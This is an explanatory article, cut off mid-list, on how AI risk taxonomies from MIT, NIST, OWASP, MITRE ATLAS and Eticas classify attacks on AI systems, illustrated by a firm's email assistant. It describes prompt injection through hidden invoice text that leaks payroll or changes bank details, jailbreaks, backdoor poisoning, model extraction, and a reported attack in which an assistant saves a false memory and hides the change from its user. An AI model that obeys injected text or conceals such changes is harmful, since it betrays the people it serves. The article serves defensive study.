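# Security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems as a category in AI risk taxonomies

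## What counts as a vulnerability or an attack in an AI system

An AI system can do harm because it works badly, because someone uses it for a bad purpose, or because someone interferes with it. AI risk taxonomies usually give interference its own category, with a name such as "security vulnerabilities and attacks". The category covers tampering with training data, copying models without permission, hiding instructions in documents, and writing prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules. Its boundaries are unsettled. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a large synthesis of published taxonomies, groups it with privacy, while other schemes put it elsewhere. Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security, a field decades older than today's AI, and some of the terms don't fit newer systems well.

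Suppose a building-supply firm with sixty staff buys an office assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The firm licenses the model from a developer and trains it further every month on its own correspondence. The assistant reads incoming email, labels each message urgent, routine or suspicious, looks things up in the firm's files, keeps notes from one day to the next, and can send messages by itself. The software places the firm's standing instructions before each email. One of these instructions is never to send payroll records to outsiders.

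### Risk, vulnerability, attack and threat model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a glossary of security terms drawn from federal documents. Its most common definition of *risk* is a function of the harm an event would do and the likelihood that it happens. For a firm, the event might be a stranger obtaining its payroll file. The harm is much the same however the file gets out. The likelihood depends on whether a weakness exists, whether anyone wants the file, and what protections are in place, so a list of weaknesses alone is not enough to estimate risk.

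A vulnerability is the weakness itself. NIST's *vulnerability* entry collects more than a dozen definitions, which differ on whether accidents count. Several include weaknesses that someone could exploit on purpose or trigger by mistake, while others mention only exploitation. Under the broader definitions, it is a security matter if an AI assistant sends the payroll file to the wrong J. Smith because two addresses look alike. The narrower sense, a weakness that someone could exploit to make a system do what its owner or user does not want, keeps security separate from plain unreliability. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses this narrower sense for AI and gives wrong predictions, privacy leaks, degraded performance and manipulation as examples of the resulting effects.

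An attack is a deliberate attempt to exploit a vulnerability, whether or not it succeeds. Most of the definitions in NIST's *attack* entry cover failed attempts, but one requires the "realization of some specific threat". Under the broader definition, a malicious email is still an attack if the AI assistant ignores it. Researchers who report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their stated goal, need the broader definition because the total includes failed attempts.

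In AI research, a threat model usually states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can access. NIST's entry for *threat modeling* is broader, describing a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defense. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST report on attacks and their terminology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker has little more than the interface open to ordinary users, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but researchers make them to test a system against the worst case.

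Attackers differ in their access to the assistant as well as in what they know about it. A stranger with the firm's email address controls only the emails they send it, an employee can question it all day, and the developer's own staff could alter the model. Anyone who calls the assistant secure has to say which of these people it is secure against.

### The three properties that security protects

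Computer security traditionally protects three properties of information, which NIST defines in its *information security* entry. Confidentiality means enforcing authorised limits on who may see information, "including means for protecting personal privacy and proprietary information". Integrity means guarding against improper change or destruction. Availability means timely and reliable access. The payroll file reaching a stranger's inbox is a loss of confidentiality, a forged figure in the file is a loss of integrity, and an assistant being too overloaded to open the file is a loss of availability.

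The standard definition of a security property therefore includes personal privacy, even outside AI. AI researchers blur the line between privacy and security further. Vassilev and colleagues note that the field tends to say "privacy" where older security taxonomies say "confidentiality", even for the theft of a model's internal details.

The meaning of integrity has also broadened. In the glossary, it concerns whether someone has altered information. For Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker violates an AI system's integrity by forcing it to perform against its intended purpose and in the attacker's favour. A fraudster who chose the assistant's answers could therefore violate its integrity without altering any file on the firm's server.

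### The attack families

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. If f is the part of the assistant that labels mail, and x is a fraudulent message that it correctly labels suspicious, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes f(x + δ) come out as "routine". The change can be no larger than some limit ε, which keeps the message convincing to a human reader. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate which small changes affect the label most. An attacker with query access tries variants and observes the results. Either way, the attack compromises the system's integrity without altering the firm's software.

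Attackers already use a crude technique similar to this one. In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*, staff of the email security company Sublime Security describe phishing emails padded with harmless text in a font too small for people to see. The padding was a sportswear newsletter in one case and a whole romance novel in another, and it seems meant to make the message look innocent to an AI filter. Sublime counted a few dozen cases in one week and did not see the trick work. Attackers also design inputs to reduce availability by making the model do so much computation that everyone's requests slow down.

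Poisoning happens earlier, during training. Because the firm retrains the model on its own mail, an outsider can add to the training data by writing to the firm. Repeated harmless messages from an invented supplier may teach the model to treat everything from that sender as routine. Mail systems were among the first targets. Vassilev and colleagues trace the poisoning of spam filters to 2008. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the assistant behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a certain phrase, and then does what the attacker chose. Ordinary testing is unlikely to include that phrase. Backdoors can also survive later training, so the firm's monthly update might not remove one that came with the licensed model.

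Poisoning usually breaks integrity, but it can also affect the other properties. An attacker who corrupts enough of the data makes the labels useless to everyone, which Vassilev and colleagues class as a loss of availability. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a catalogue from Japan's AI Safety Institute, also lists poisoning that makes a model leak the rest of its training data.

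Two other kinds of attack require only sending the model questions and reading its answers. In model extraction, a rival writes to the firm's customer address thousands of times and uses the replies to work out the model's internals or to train an imitation. Vassilev and colleagues cite a successful attack on commercial language models that recovered the width of the model's internal representations and, up to some mathematical symmetries, one of its layers. Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. For example, someone who suspects that the firm drafted a dismissal letter could test whether the model was trained on its text. One method is to build "shadow" models whose training data the attacker knows, learn how their outputs differ between records they were trained on and records they were not, and look for the same differences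 in the target model's outputs. Both attacks break confidentiality, but extraction mainly takes a company's property, while membership inference exposes a person.

In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, as when an employee finds a wording that gets it to write a fraudulent letter. Vassilev and colleagues give two general reasons why this works: training to follow instructions can conflict with training to refuse, and a request can take a form that the model can process but the safety training never covered, such as an uncommon language. It is harder to say which property has failed, since AISI Japan classifies the bypassing of safeguards under integrity, Vassilev and colleagues give it a separate heading for misuse, and some schemes do not treat it as a security matter at all.

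Prompt injection exploits the way an application combines its own instructions with other people's text in a single prompt. In the direct form, the user writes the overriding text, as when an employee tells the assistant to ignore its payroll rule and reveal a colleague's salary. This overlaps with jailbreaking, and many people use the terms interchangeably. In the indirect form, the text arrives inside a document, web page or message, and the user is usually the victim. An attacker might use hidden text in an invoice to make the firm's assistant forward the payroll file (confidentiality), report new bank details for a supplier (integrity), or refuse all further work on an order (availability).

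The invoice example closely resembles a reported attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes October 2026 research by Barracuda, a security vendor, on emails that carry one lure for the human reader and another for the AI that summarises the inbox. One hidden block contained instructions for the AI to add a false priority item changing a vendor's payment details. Barracuda did not say how common the campaign was, and it sells protection against such attacks.

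When an assistant keeps notes between sessions, a prompt injection can produce something close to poisoning, without any training. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a single email caused an assistant to save a false fact about its user, leave the change out of its reply, and act on the false fact in a later session. Across 56 test cases, the full sequence worked in 87.5% of background runs against OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, running on GPT-5.4. The runs began with the email already in the inbox, so the test did not measure how many such messages a spam filter would stop.

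The remaining attacks go through the software and hardware around the model. The firm depends on a software supply chain of model files, code libraries and plug-ins that other people wrote. Someone can embed executable code in a model file so that it runs when the firm loads the model, and AISI Japan lists full compromise of the system as the result. An intruder with access to the hardware can breach confidentiality by inferring what users typed from traces in a processor's cache, or breach integrity by disturbing the memory chips until the model malfunctions.

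Stealing a model through conventional hacking is a borderline case, since the firm loses its model however the attack is classified. AISI Japan excludes theft through a flaw in a network device because the thief never interferes with the model's training, inputs or outputs. Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave attacks on the hosting platform to ordinary cybersecurity.

### Why there may be no line of code to fix

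An ordinary software vulnerability is a weakness in a program, usually at a specific place in the code. Both people and AI systems can find such flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which one AI system identified 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. This is a use of AI against other programs rather than an attack on AI, but it shows how definite software flaws are.

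Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a classic website flaw, because a language model also receives instructions and data through one channel. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a box meant for data, such as a surname, and the database runs it. Sending the command and the surname separately prevents this, because the database can then never mistake one for the other. David C accepts the resemblance in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, but thinks it is dangerous because it suggests that the same fix is available. A language model has no separate categories for instructions and data, and only predicts what comes next in a sequence of text. Developers can train a model to give less weight to commands in an email, which makes it less likely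 to follow them but doesn't separate instructions from data.

The other families have a similar difficulty. No programmer wrote the rule the assistant uses to label mail, which is spread over a vast number of learned values. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, finds that patches for machine-learning flaws are often only partial fixes that cost money or reduce performance, and that many systems may be inherently vulnerable. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI vendors handle reports of flaws, raises the question of how a data scientist "patches" anything, with retraining as the obvious but expensive option.

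Learned behaviour can meet an existing definition of a software vulnerability. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, defines a vulnerability on its *Vulnerability* page as "conditions or behaviors" that allow someone to violate a security policy, and lists design decisions and unexpected interactions among the causes. The study of vendors also found that a flaw is most likely to qualify for a reward when the vendor's rules describe it by the security policy it violates, and more likely to fall outside the rules when it has a label such as "jailbreak".

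Much of the system around the model is ordinary code, too, and the firm can change it. David C recommends a rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be unable to open the payroll file, whatever instructions the email contained. This would reduce the risk without removing the vulnerability, but the assistant could do less with outside mail.

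### What a risk taxonomy is for

A risk taxonomy sorts possible harms, or their causes, into named categories. People use one to check for anything they have overlooked, to count incidents or research papers by type, and to decide who should handle a problem. Vassilev and colleagues emphasize a common language, which matters because specialists in machine learning and cybersecurity have long used different words for the same events. Ordinary software has established public catalogues of flaws, but according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, AI has no widely accepted equivalent, and existing attempts are incomplete or inconsistent.

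Taxonomies are inconsistent partly because there are several reasonable ways to sort risks. A scheme can sort by cause (who or what brought the harm about, whether they meant to, and at what stage), by harm (who loses what), or by attack technique. Each would classify the four incidents at the building-supply firm differently.

| What happens | Cause | Harm | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk mistypes an address and the assistant sends the payroll file to a stranger | Human error during use | Staff lose privacy | None |
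| Hidden text in an invoice makes the assistant send the payroll file | Outsider, on purpose, during use | Staff lose privacy | Indirect prompt injection |
| A phrase planted in the training data makes the assistant send the payroll file | Outsider, on purpose, before use | Staff lose privacy | Backdoor poisoning |
| An employee gets the assistant to write fraudulent letters to customers | User, on purpose, during use | Customers lose money | Jailbreak |

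Sorting risks by harm puts the three payroll leaks together and leaves no category for security. If risks are sorted by technique instead, the clerk's slip doesn't fit any category. A list that mixes the two principles, with "privacy" named for what people lose and "attacks" named for what someone does, will have two categories that fit the invoice.

AISI Japan's catalogue lists twelve types of attack and fifteen kinds of impact, and gives a rough measure of how complicated the links between them are. Prompt injection alone leads to nine of the impacts, spread over confidentiality, integrity and availability, while leaked training data can result from six of the attack types. Between the first edition in March 2025 and the second in April 2026, AISI Japan added two types of attack and renamed three, and the list of impacts grew by four.

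## How literature reviews put security beside privacy

The MIT AI Risk Repository is the best-known attempt to merge the published lists of AI risks into one. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) draws on 74 documents that each propose a classification of AI risks. The researchers copied out the categories, which gave them 1,725 entries, and sorted these once by cause and once by the kind of hazard or harm. The sorting by hazard or harm, called the Domain Taxonomy, has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Its second domain, "Privacy & security", has one subdomain for privacy (2.1) and one for security (2.2).

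The pairing matters beyond this paper because the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the project behind the repository, also uses the same scheme in its published collections of AI incidents, laws and expert opinions. The team arrived at the pairing after a few rounds of trial and error and recorded most of the steps in its supplementary notes.

### Collecting the lists

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers. They looked for English-language texts whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI with "framework", "taxonomy" or "review" and with "risk", "harm" or "hazard". Following up citations and asking experts brought the total to 17,288 records. Two people screened titles and abstracts using a program that learns from their decisions which records to show next. They stopped after 7,945 records, once a run of fifty had produced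 nothing relevant. The team read 91 texts in full and kept 43. By December 2025, they had added another 31 from recommendations.

Only 25 of the 74 documents are peer-reviewed journal articles. The rest are preprints, conference papers and reports. Slattery and colleagues found that 32 of the 74 don't describe their method in any detail and that only 12 define risk. An entry in the database therefore means that somebody thought a risk worth listing, and the basis could be an experiment, a panel of experts or an older list.

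### How the security category got its place

The team built the Domain Taxonomy using best-fit framework synthesis, a method from health research. The researcher starts with a published framework that seems close to what is needed, rather than inventing every category from scratch, and tries to place the entries in it. The researcher then looks for common themes among the entries that don't fit, adds, renames or splits categories accordingly, and tries again with more entries. This continues until every relevant entry has a place.

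This approach is quick, but the starting framework influences the result. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that it creates a "lens" that may not match the thinking behind the original documents. They tried to limit this effect by coding each risk in the documents' own words.

They started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. They chose it because it was among the most cited in their collection, had one of the most comprehensive sets of categories, and had gone through several versions. The taxonomy divides six areas into twenty kinds of risk. One area, "Information Hazards", has two entries, one for a model leaking sensitive information and one for a model correctly inferring it. The label of the second entry mentions "privacy or security", but the hazard is still that someone learns a secret. Cybersecurity also appears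 under "Malicious Uses", as the risk that a model will help people write code for attacks on others. The framework doesn't cover attacks on the model itself.

A team member tried the framework on 100 risks. The risks that most often did not fit any of its categories were failures and limitations of AI systems, and vulnerabilities that threaten a system's performance or integrity. A second trial used another 100 risks, and a third used the remaining 577 from the original 43 documents. The table shows the relevant headings across the first two rounds.

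| Stage | Second area | Where security went | Where robustness went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues (2022) | Information Hazards | No entry | No entry |
| After the first 100 risks | Information & Security | Second area, beside privacy | New seventh area, "AI system capability & safety" |
| After 200 risks | Privacy & security | Second area, beside privacy | Seventh area, now "AI system safety, failures & limitations" |

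The first-round notes list failures and vulnerabilities together as a single problem and propose a new category for "technical or performance issues in AI systems". Only the failures went into that category. The vulnerabilities went into the existing information area, which was given a wider name to hold them. The notes include no explanation for this, but it was possibly because "security" already appeared in the label of an entry there and many attacks end with information reaching the wrong person. A team that started from a framework with a section on technical faults and none on information might well have put security beside robustness.

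The third round added short definitions and split one category in the seventh domain, but did not change the privacy and security pair. The repository has since grown from 777 entries to 1,725, and the seven domains have stayed the same. The one new subdomain, for risks that arise when several AI systems interact, includes "new security vulnerabilities" in its definition. A weakness in how two assistants exchange messages could therefore be classified under security or under the new subdomain.

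### What the category contains

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines the security category as exploitable vulnerabilities in "AI systems, software development toolchains, and hardware". These can result in unauthorised access, breaches of data and privacy, or manipulation that makes a system produce unsafe outputs or behave unsafely. Of the three traditional aims of computer security, the definition covers confidentiality and integrity but leaves out availability. It also includes privacy breaches as a possible result of an attack, so the security and privacy categories overlap.

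A longer description in the supplement gives four groups of examples:

- **Toolchains.** Developers can introduce weaknesses by accident through automated code generators, deep-learning libraries such as PyTorch, or the tangle of dependencies between pieces of software.
- **External tools.** An AI application may call a web service that is unreliable or under an attacker's control.
- **Hardware and networks.** Flaws in graphics processors can let someone read or alter a model's parameters during training. Attackers can also disrupt the network that links the training machines, which is the one place where availability comes in.
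- **Direct manipulation.** This group includes altered inputs, poisoning and extraction. It also includes prompts that make a model produce biased or unsafe output, which the description calls "jailbreaking".

Most of the attacks on the building-supply firm's assistant fall into the last group, including the false supplier planted in its training data, the rival who copies the model by questioning it, and the employee who talks the assistant into writing fraudulent letters. The invoice with hidden instructions is harder to place because it arrives from outside, as in the second group, but manipulates the model, as in the fourth, and the description doesn't mention prompt injection by name.

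That omission may reflect when the team wrote the description and which documents they used. The first three groups each cite only a 2024 risk taxonomy for language-model systems by Cui and colleagues. The whole description cites five documents, all from the original 43. The supplement's coverage table now marks 25 documents as having at least one entry in the security category, and twelve of those were added to the repository later. The counts therefore include newer work than the description does.

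The privacy category covers accidents, such as a model repeating a medical record from its training data, but the supplement also lists some attacks there, including membership inference and prompts designed to extract private information. The category also covers company secrets. Its best-known example is Samsung employees giving confidential company material to OpenAI by using ChatGPT to help with code. The scheme therefore counts a company secret leaked by careless staff as a privacy risk, but counts a rival copying a model through its replies as a security risk.

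The robustness category (7.3) also overlaps with security. It covers systems that lack a needed skill, meet conditions their training did not prepare them for, can't cope with unusual changes to their inputs, or contain design errors. The supplement lists noise, invalid data and "adversarial inputs from a malicious attacker" as sources of unusual changes, but it also lists, under security, small changes designed to deceive a model. A fraudulent email altered until the assistant labels it routine fits both descriptions. One database entry reads "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift", where distribution shift means that the data a system meets in use differ from the data it learned from. The entry covers both attacks and ordinary change, but it can have only one code.

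### How often the documents list it

The first two rows below come from the supplement. The others are estimates based on them, using the 1,506 entries that the team could place in the Domain Taxonomy.

| | Security (2.2) | Privacy (2.1) | Robustness (7.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of risks | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Share of documents | 34% | 56% | 56% |
| Risks, roughly | 105 | 75 | 120 |
| Documents, roughly | 25 | 41 | 41 |
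| Risks per covering document | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

Security looks more important than privacy in the first row and less important in the second. The rows differ because a document that covers security has about four entries on it on average, while one that covers privacy has about two (last row). Because the published percentages are rounded, the averages could be anywhere from 3.9 to 4.5 for security and from 1.7 to 2.0 for privacy.

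The difference probably comes from how people write about the two subjects. Computer security researchers have long named attacks individually, so a writer who covers security is likely to give poisoning, extraction and jailbreaks separate headings. Privacy often gets one heading for leaks and perhaps another for inference. Splitting one heading into four adds three risks to the database even if the dangers covered are the same, so the share of documents that include a category is a better measure of how widely people recognise it. Security is well behind privacy on that measure, as about two-thirds of the documents have no separate entry for it.

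Neither measure indicates how likely or how serious attacks are. Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. The documents are also not independent of each other. They include three papers by Weidinger's group, all with a privacy entry and none with a security entry, so the framework that Slattery and colleagues started from is also part of the evidence. This makes little difference here, because if the three papers counted as one, privacy would appear in 55% of documents and security in 35%.

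Security is a little more common among the documents added later. It has an entry in 13 of the 41 original documents with codable risks and in 12 of the 31 later ones. Privacy has an entry in 25 of the 41 and 16 of the 31. The increase for security could reflect growing interest in attacks, but the numbers are small and the later documents came from recommendations rather than a systematic search.

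The coverage table also allows a rough test of whether the literature treats security and privacy as a pair. Of the 25 documents with a security entry, 17 also have one on privacy, 17 have one on robustness, and 18 have one on some kind of misuse. Privacy appears alongside security no more often than robustness does, which is some evidence that authors don't generally think of security and privacy as a pair. The evidence is weak, because a document can list two risks without its authors thinking them related.

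### Who causes the risks

The repository's other scheme, the Causal Taxonomy, labels each risk by its cause (a human, an AI system, or something else or unclear), by whether the outcome is intentional, and by whether it happens before or after deployment. The next table compares the three categories and adds the three misuse subdomains, which cover influence campaigns and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, and fraud.

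| How the documents present the risk | Security (2.2) | Privacy (2.1) | Robustness (7.3) | Misuse (4.1 to 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human causes it | 78% | 26% | 18% | 72–81% |
| An AI system causes it | 5% | 60% | 66% | 6–14% |
| Intentional | 75% | 13% | 5% | 82–89% |
| Unintentional | 14% | 55% | 72% | 3% or less |
| Before deployment | 23% | 13% | 22% | 3% or less |
| After deployment | 58% | 56% | 52% | 89–94% |

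Security risks resemble misuse risks in their causes, while privacy risks are closer to robustness risks. The typical security risk involves a person deliberately interfering with a system, and 69% of security entries are classified as both human and intentional, compared with only 12% of privacy entries. The most common privacy risk is an AI system unintentionally revealing information, such as an assistant that repeats a line from a colleague's dismissal letter because the letter was in its training data.

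Security and misuse differ in timing. Nearly all misuse happens after deployment, since people need a working system to misuse. Almost a quarter of the security entries come before deployment, as one would expect of poisoned data and compromised software libraries.

A category with "attacks" in its name was bound to score high on intent, because attacks are deliberate by definition. The 14% of security entries that are unintentional may be more informative, since they show that the category also includes weaknesses nobody has exploited or planted. The coders recorded how each document presents a risk. "The model leaks personal data" counts as a risk caused by AI, even though people chose the data and decided to release the model. The same leak would have received a different code if the document had blamed careless engineers, so some of the gap between privacy and security comes from wording.

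Even so, the gap is too large for that to be the only explanation, and it makes the pairing awkward to use. Slattery and colleagues could fairly reply that the Domain Taxonomy is meant to sort risks by outcome, not by cause. The pairing is natural for attacks that end in a privacy breach, but less so for a poisoned spam filter or a jailbroken chatbot, which may not expose anyone's information. The MIT AI Risk Initiative summarises the whole domain as unauthorised access to sensitive information together with vulnerabilities that malicious actors can exploit. This describes the security half well, but most entries in the privacy half don't involve an intruder.

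Averages for "Privacy & security" as a single unit describe neither of its two subdomains well. About half of the risks across both are intentional, but the share is three-quarters in one and about an eighth in the other. The two also require different safeguards. A firm worried about accidental leaks can keep payroll records out of the training data, but that does nothing to stop a stranger from sending the assistant a malicious invoice. For most purposes, it makes sense to treat the two subdomains separately.

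### How reliable the coding is

Three people coded the risks, but only one person coded each risk, consulting the rest of the team "where relevant". At earlier stages, two screeners agreed on 21 of 23 trial records, and a duplicate check on a tenth of the full texts found no disagreements. Those checks covered which documents to include, so they don't show whether two people would put the same risk in the same category. Slattery and colleagues say they have not formally studied this with outside users.

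This gap matters for security because so many of its risks also touch another category. The team describes the seven domains as overlapping, but when a risk fit more than one, the coder put it in the "single most relevant category". A coder could reasonably put an entry on prompts that extract personal data under privacy, because of what is lost, or under security, because of how it happens. Security has only about 30 more entries than privacy, so moving 15 from security to privacy would make them roughly equal. The differences in cause are much more robust, since no plausible amount of recoding would turn 13% into 75%.

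The share of documents also depends on where the coder files single entries. If a document has only one entry on security and the coder files it under another category, the document drops out of the count. This may have happened to NIST's 2024 profile of the risks of generative AI. Its "information security" entry covers both AI-assisted hacking and attacks on AI systems, but the coverage table lists ten subdomains for the profile and the security category is not among them.

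Most likely, the coder took the hacking as the main point and chose the misuse subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons, which is 4.2 in the paper and 4.3 on the project's website. The profile does have a mark there, but that subdomain also covers chemical and biological weapons, which the profile discusses under another heading, so the mark could come from that. The entry might also be among the 13% that got no domain code. The table marks whole documents, not single entries, so it can't show which happened. A document can therefore cover attacks on AI without having a mark under security. The 34% is best read as the share of documents with at least one risk that a coder thought was mainly about security.

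A bigger limitation is that the team excluded any document devoted to one category of risk, because they wanted broad classifications. They added this rule after registering their plan for the review. The rule is a sensible way to keep a general survey manageable, but it tends to exclude the most careful work on classifying attacks. The 74 documents include neither the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues nor *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide that sorts known attacks into eleven types.

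Slattery and colleagues do not explain either absence, and the rule may not be the only reason. Both texts appeared after the database search, so someone would have had to recommend them for inclusion. The search terms may also have made security research harder to find, since they required "risk", "harm" or "hazard" and did not include "attack", "threat" or "vulnerability" as alternatives.

The team did not always apply the rule, either. The collection includes a paper on harm to animals and a report on multi-agent risks, each covering just one subdomain. The multi-agent category shows how many entries a specialised document can add. Only five documents cover it, but it holds about 3% of all the risks, or around nine entries per document. If the team had included the guide by Kiribuchi and colleagues and counted each type of attack as one risk, the security category would have grown by about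 a tenth.

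## How standards bodies and security groups sort the same attacks

Standards bodies and security groups write taxonomies for people who have to defend a system. The writers are mostly specialists who decide among themselves which attacks matter and how to group them, whereas the MIT team merged other people's lists of risks. Security taxonomies usually start with an attacker and the attacker's goal, which affects where they place privacy.

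### Sorting by the attacker's goal

The March 2025 edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), by Vassilev and colleagues, gives a detailed classification, but only of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. It leaves out harm that occurs without an adversary, such as from ordinary inaccuracy or a clerk mistyping an address.

The report has separate taxonomies for predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers, and generative AI, which produces new text or images. The firm's assistant labels incoming mail and writes replies, so it falls under both. Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack by the type of system, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

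For predictive AI, attackers' three goals match the traditional security properties of availability, integrity and confidentiality (here called privacy). An attacker's capabilities might include control over some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the finished model's inputs, or might be limited to sending queries. Attackers also differ in whether they can choose the labels on the training examples they add. The firm's invented supplier can't choose the labels on its messages. The messages are harmless, so whoever marks them "routine" is right, and checking the labels for errors won't reveal the attack.

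Sorting attacks by the attacker's capabilities as well as goals helps a defender see where to intervene. A backdoor attacker usually needs to control both the training data, to plant the trigger, and a later input, to set it off, so the firm has two chances to stop the attack. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature needs both. An attacker who slows the assistant down with requests that take a lot of computation only needs to be able to send queries, so vetting the training data would not help.

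The generative taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which attackers try to get round the safeguards meant to prevent harmful use of a model. Jailbreaks therefore count as attacks on those safeguards. The employee who talks the assistant into writing fraudulent letters has attacked its training to refuse, whether or not he uses the letters.

An index lists each attack under every goal it can serve, so the thirteen kinds of attack on generative AI appear in twenty places. Prompt injection appears under all four goals, and indirect prompt injection under all except misuse. The index also has a heading for supply chain attacks, which are a route into the system rather than a goal, so it sorts attacks by both goal and route.

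Nine of the index's twenty places for generative AI are under privacy, compared with four of sixteen for predictive AI. This is probably because a chatbot can leak more, including its instructions, its users' conversations and any files it can open. These counts don't measure how often such attacks happen. The count of sixteen may change, because NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues lists an error, found in June 2025, on the page with the predictive half of the index.

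OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers. Its AI Exchange is an online guide of more than 200 pages. *AI Security Overview*, which introduces the guide, lists similar goals for attackers: to disclose, deceive or disrupt. The Exchange first divides threats by whether they arise during development, through use of the model, or in some other way while the system is running. It then lists six impacts, three of which are losses of confidentiality affecting the training data, the model and user input.

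NIST and OWASP define the scope of AI security differently. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers attacks that exploit the way a model learns, while OWASP's AI Exchange covers threats to assets specific to AI, such as training data or model parameters. Stealing a model by conventional hacking therefore falls outside NIST's taxonomy but counts as an AI threat for OWASP. Both leave the theft of a customer database alone to ordinary cybersecurity.

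### Privacy inside security or beside it

AI 100-2 lists privacy loss as a possible attack goal, at the same level as loss of integrity or availability. This category covers information about the model as well as about people, so it includes both membership inference and model extraction, which the MIT repository separates.

NIST and MIT both have a privacy category, but NIST's covers only deliberate attacks, because its taxonomy leaves out accidents, while MIT's consists mostly of unintended risks. If a curious colleague uses carefully written prompts to extract a line of a dismissal letter, the leak falls under both.

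NIST has also published a generative AI profile, AI 600-1 (July 2024), which names twelve risks, with separate entries for "data privacy" and "information security". Data privacy covers the leaking or misuse of personal information, with or without an attacker. Information security includes attacks on AI systems, so a payroll file stolen through prompt injection could go under either entry. The profile is for organisations that have to manage all the risks of generative AI, including careless staff and models that memorise records, so it needs an entry that covers accidental leaks.

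*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the AI auditing company Eticas, also separates privacy from security. Its ten categories include "Privacy and Confidentiality" and "Security and Misuse". Grouping security with misuse fits the causes recorded in the MIT data, where most entries of both kinds involve people acting on purpose. The defences differ, though, because a firm can protect its own assistant from a hostile invoice but can't stop a fraudster from using another company's chatbot.

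Eticas also records the ways a risk can come about, which it calls mechanisms, separately from the risk itself. It lists three for leaks of personal information: the model reveals something a user typed in, it repeats something memorised in training, or one customer's data reaches another customer. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate the first with published test results for GPT-4-0314, a model from early 2023. It revealed email addresses in 0% of trials with no examples in the prompt, 51% with one example of such a disclosure, and 84% with three.

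Eticas gives this result an E, the lowest grade, because its method uses the worst result rather than the average. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues call them a first pass. A disclosure rate of 60% counts as the highest severity, but the threshold for memorised data is 30% because people whose data the model learned in training may not know they are exposed.

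The examples in the prompt amount to a fairly easy attack, but the E grade goes under privacy. Recording the technique as a mechanism avoids choosing between two categories for it, but a client who looks only at the grade for Security and Misuse won't learn that three examples were enough to overcome the model's default refusal.

### Sorting by the attacker's steps

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, sorts attacks by stage. Its ATLAS knowledge base copies the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary intrusions. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders, explains that each column is a tactic, the attacker's goal at that stage, and lists techniques, the methods for achieving it. Fourteen of the sixteen tactics, including reconnaissance, initial access and exfiltration (getting stolen data out), come from ATT&CK.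 The two new ones are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a copy to practise on.

CyberDefenders describes a case from 2020 in which Microsoft's own testers attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. They sent it enough queries to build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it mishandled, and used those inputs to make the original approve resources it should have denied. AI 100-2 would list this under two goals, with the copying as a loss of privacy and the false approvals as a loss of integrity. ATLAS lists it as one case with several steps, which shows that the testers copied the model in order to fool it.

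ATLAS has no column for privacy. If hidden text in an invoice makes the assistant send out the payroll file, ATLAS classes the leak as exfiltration, at the end of a chain that began with an email. It also covers ordinary software flaws when they bring the attacker closer to the AI system. Jailbreaking is a separate technique, which MITRE (2024) illustrates with a case from Verizon about Pliny the Prompter, an X user who repeatedly posts ways around the safeguards of new models.

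ATLAS draws on published research and exercises as well as crimes. In September 2025, it began to give each technique a maturity level, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. The levels help separate proven threats from theoretical ones, but they don't show how common an attack is, because a single incident is enough for the highest level.

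### Ranking what to fix first

OWASP's top-ten lists help developers decide what to work on first, and an entry can be an attack, a harm or a design mistake. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's guide, gives the August 2026 ranking for applications built on language models:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency: giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs
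4. Supply chain
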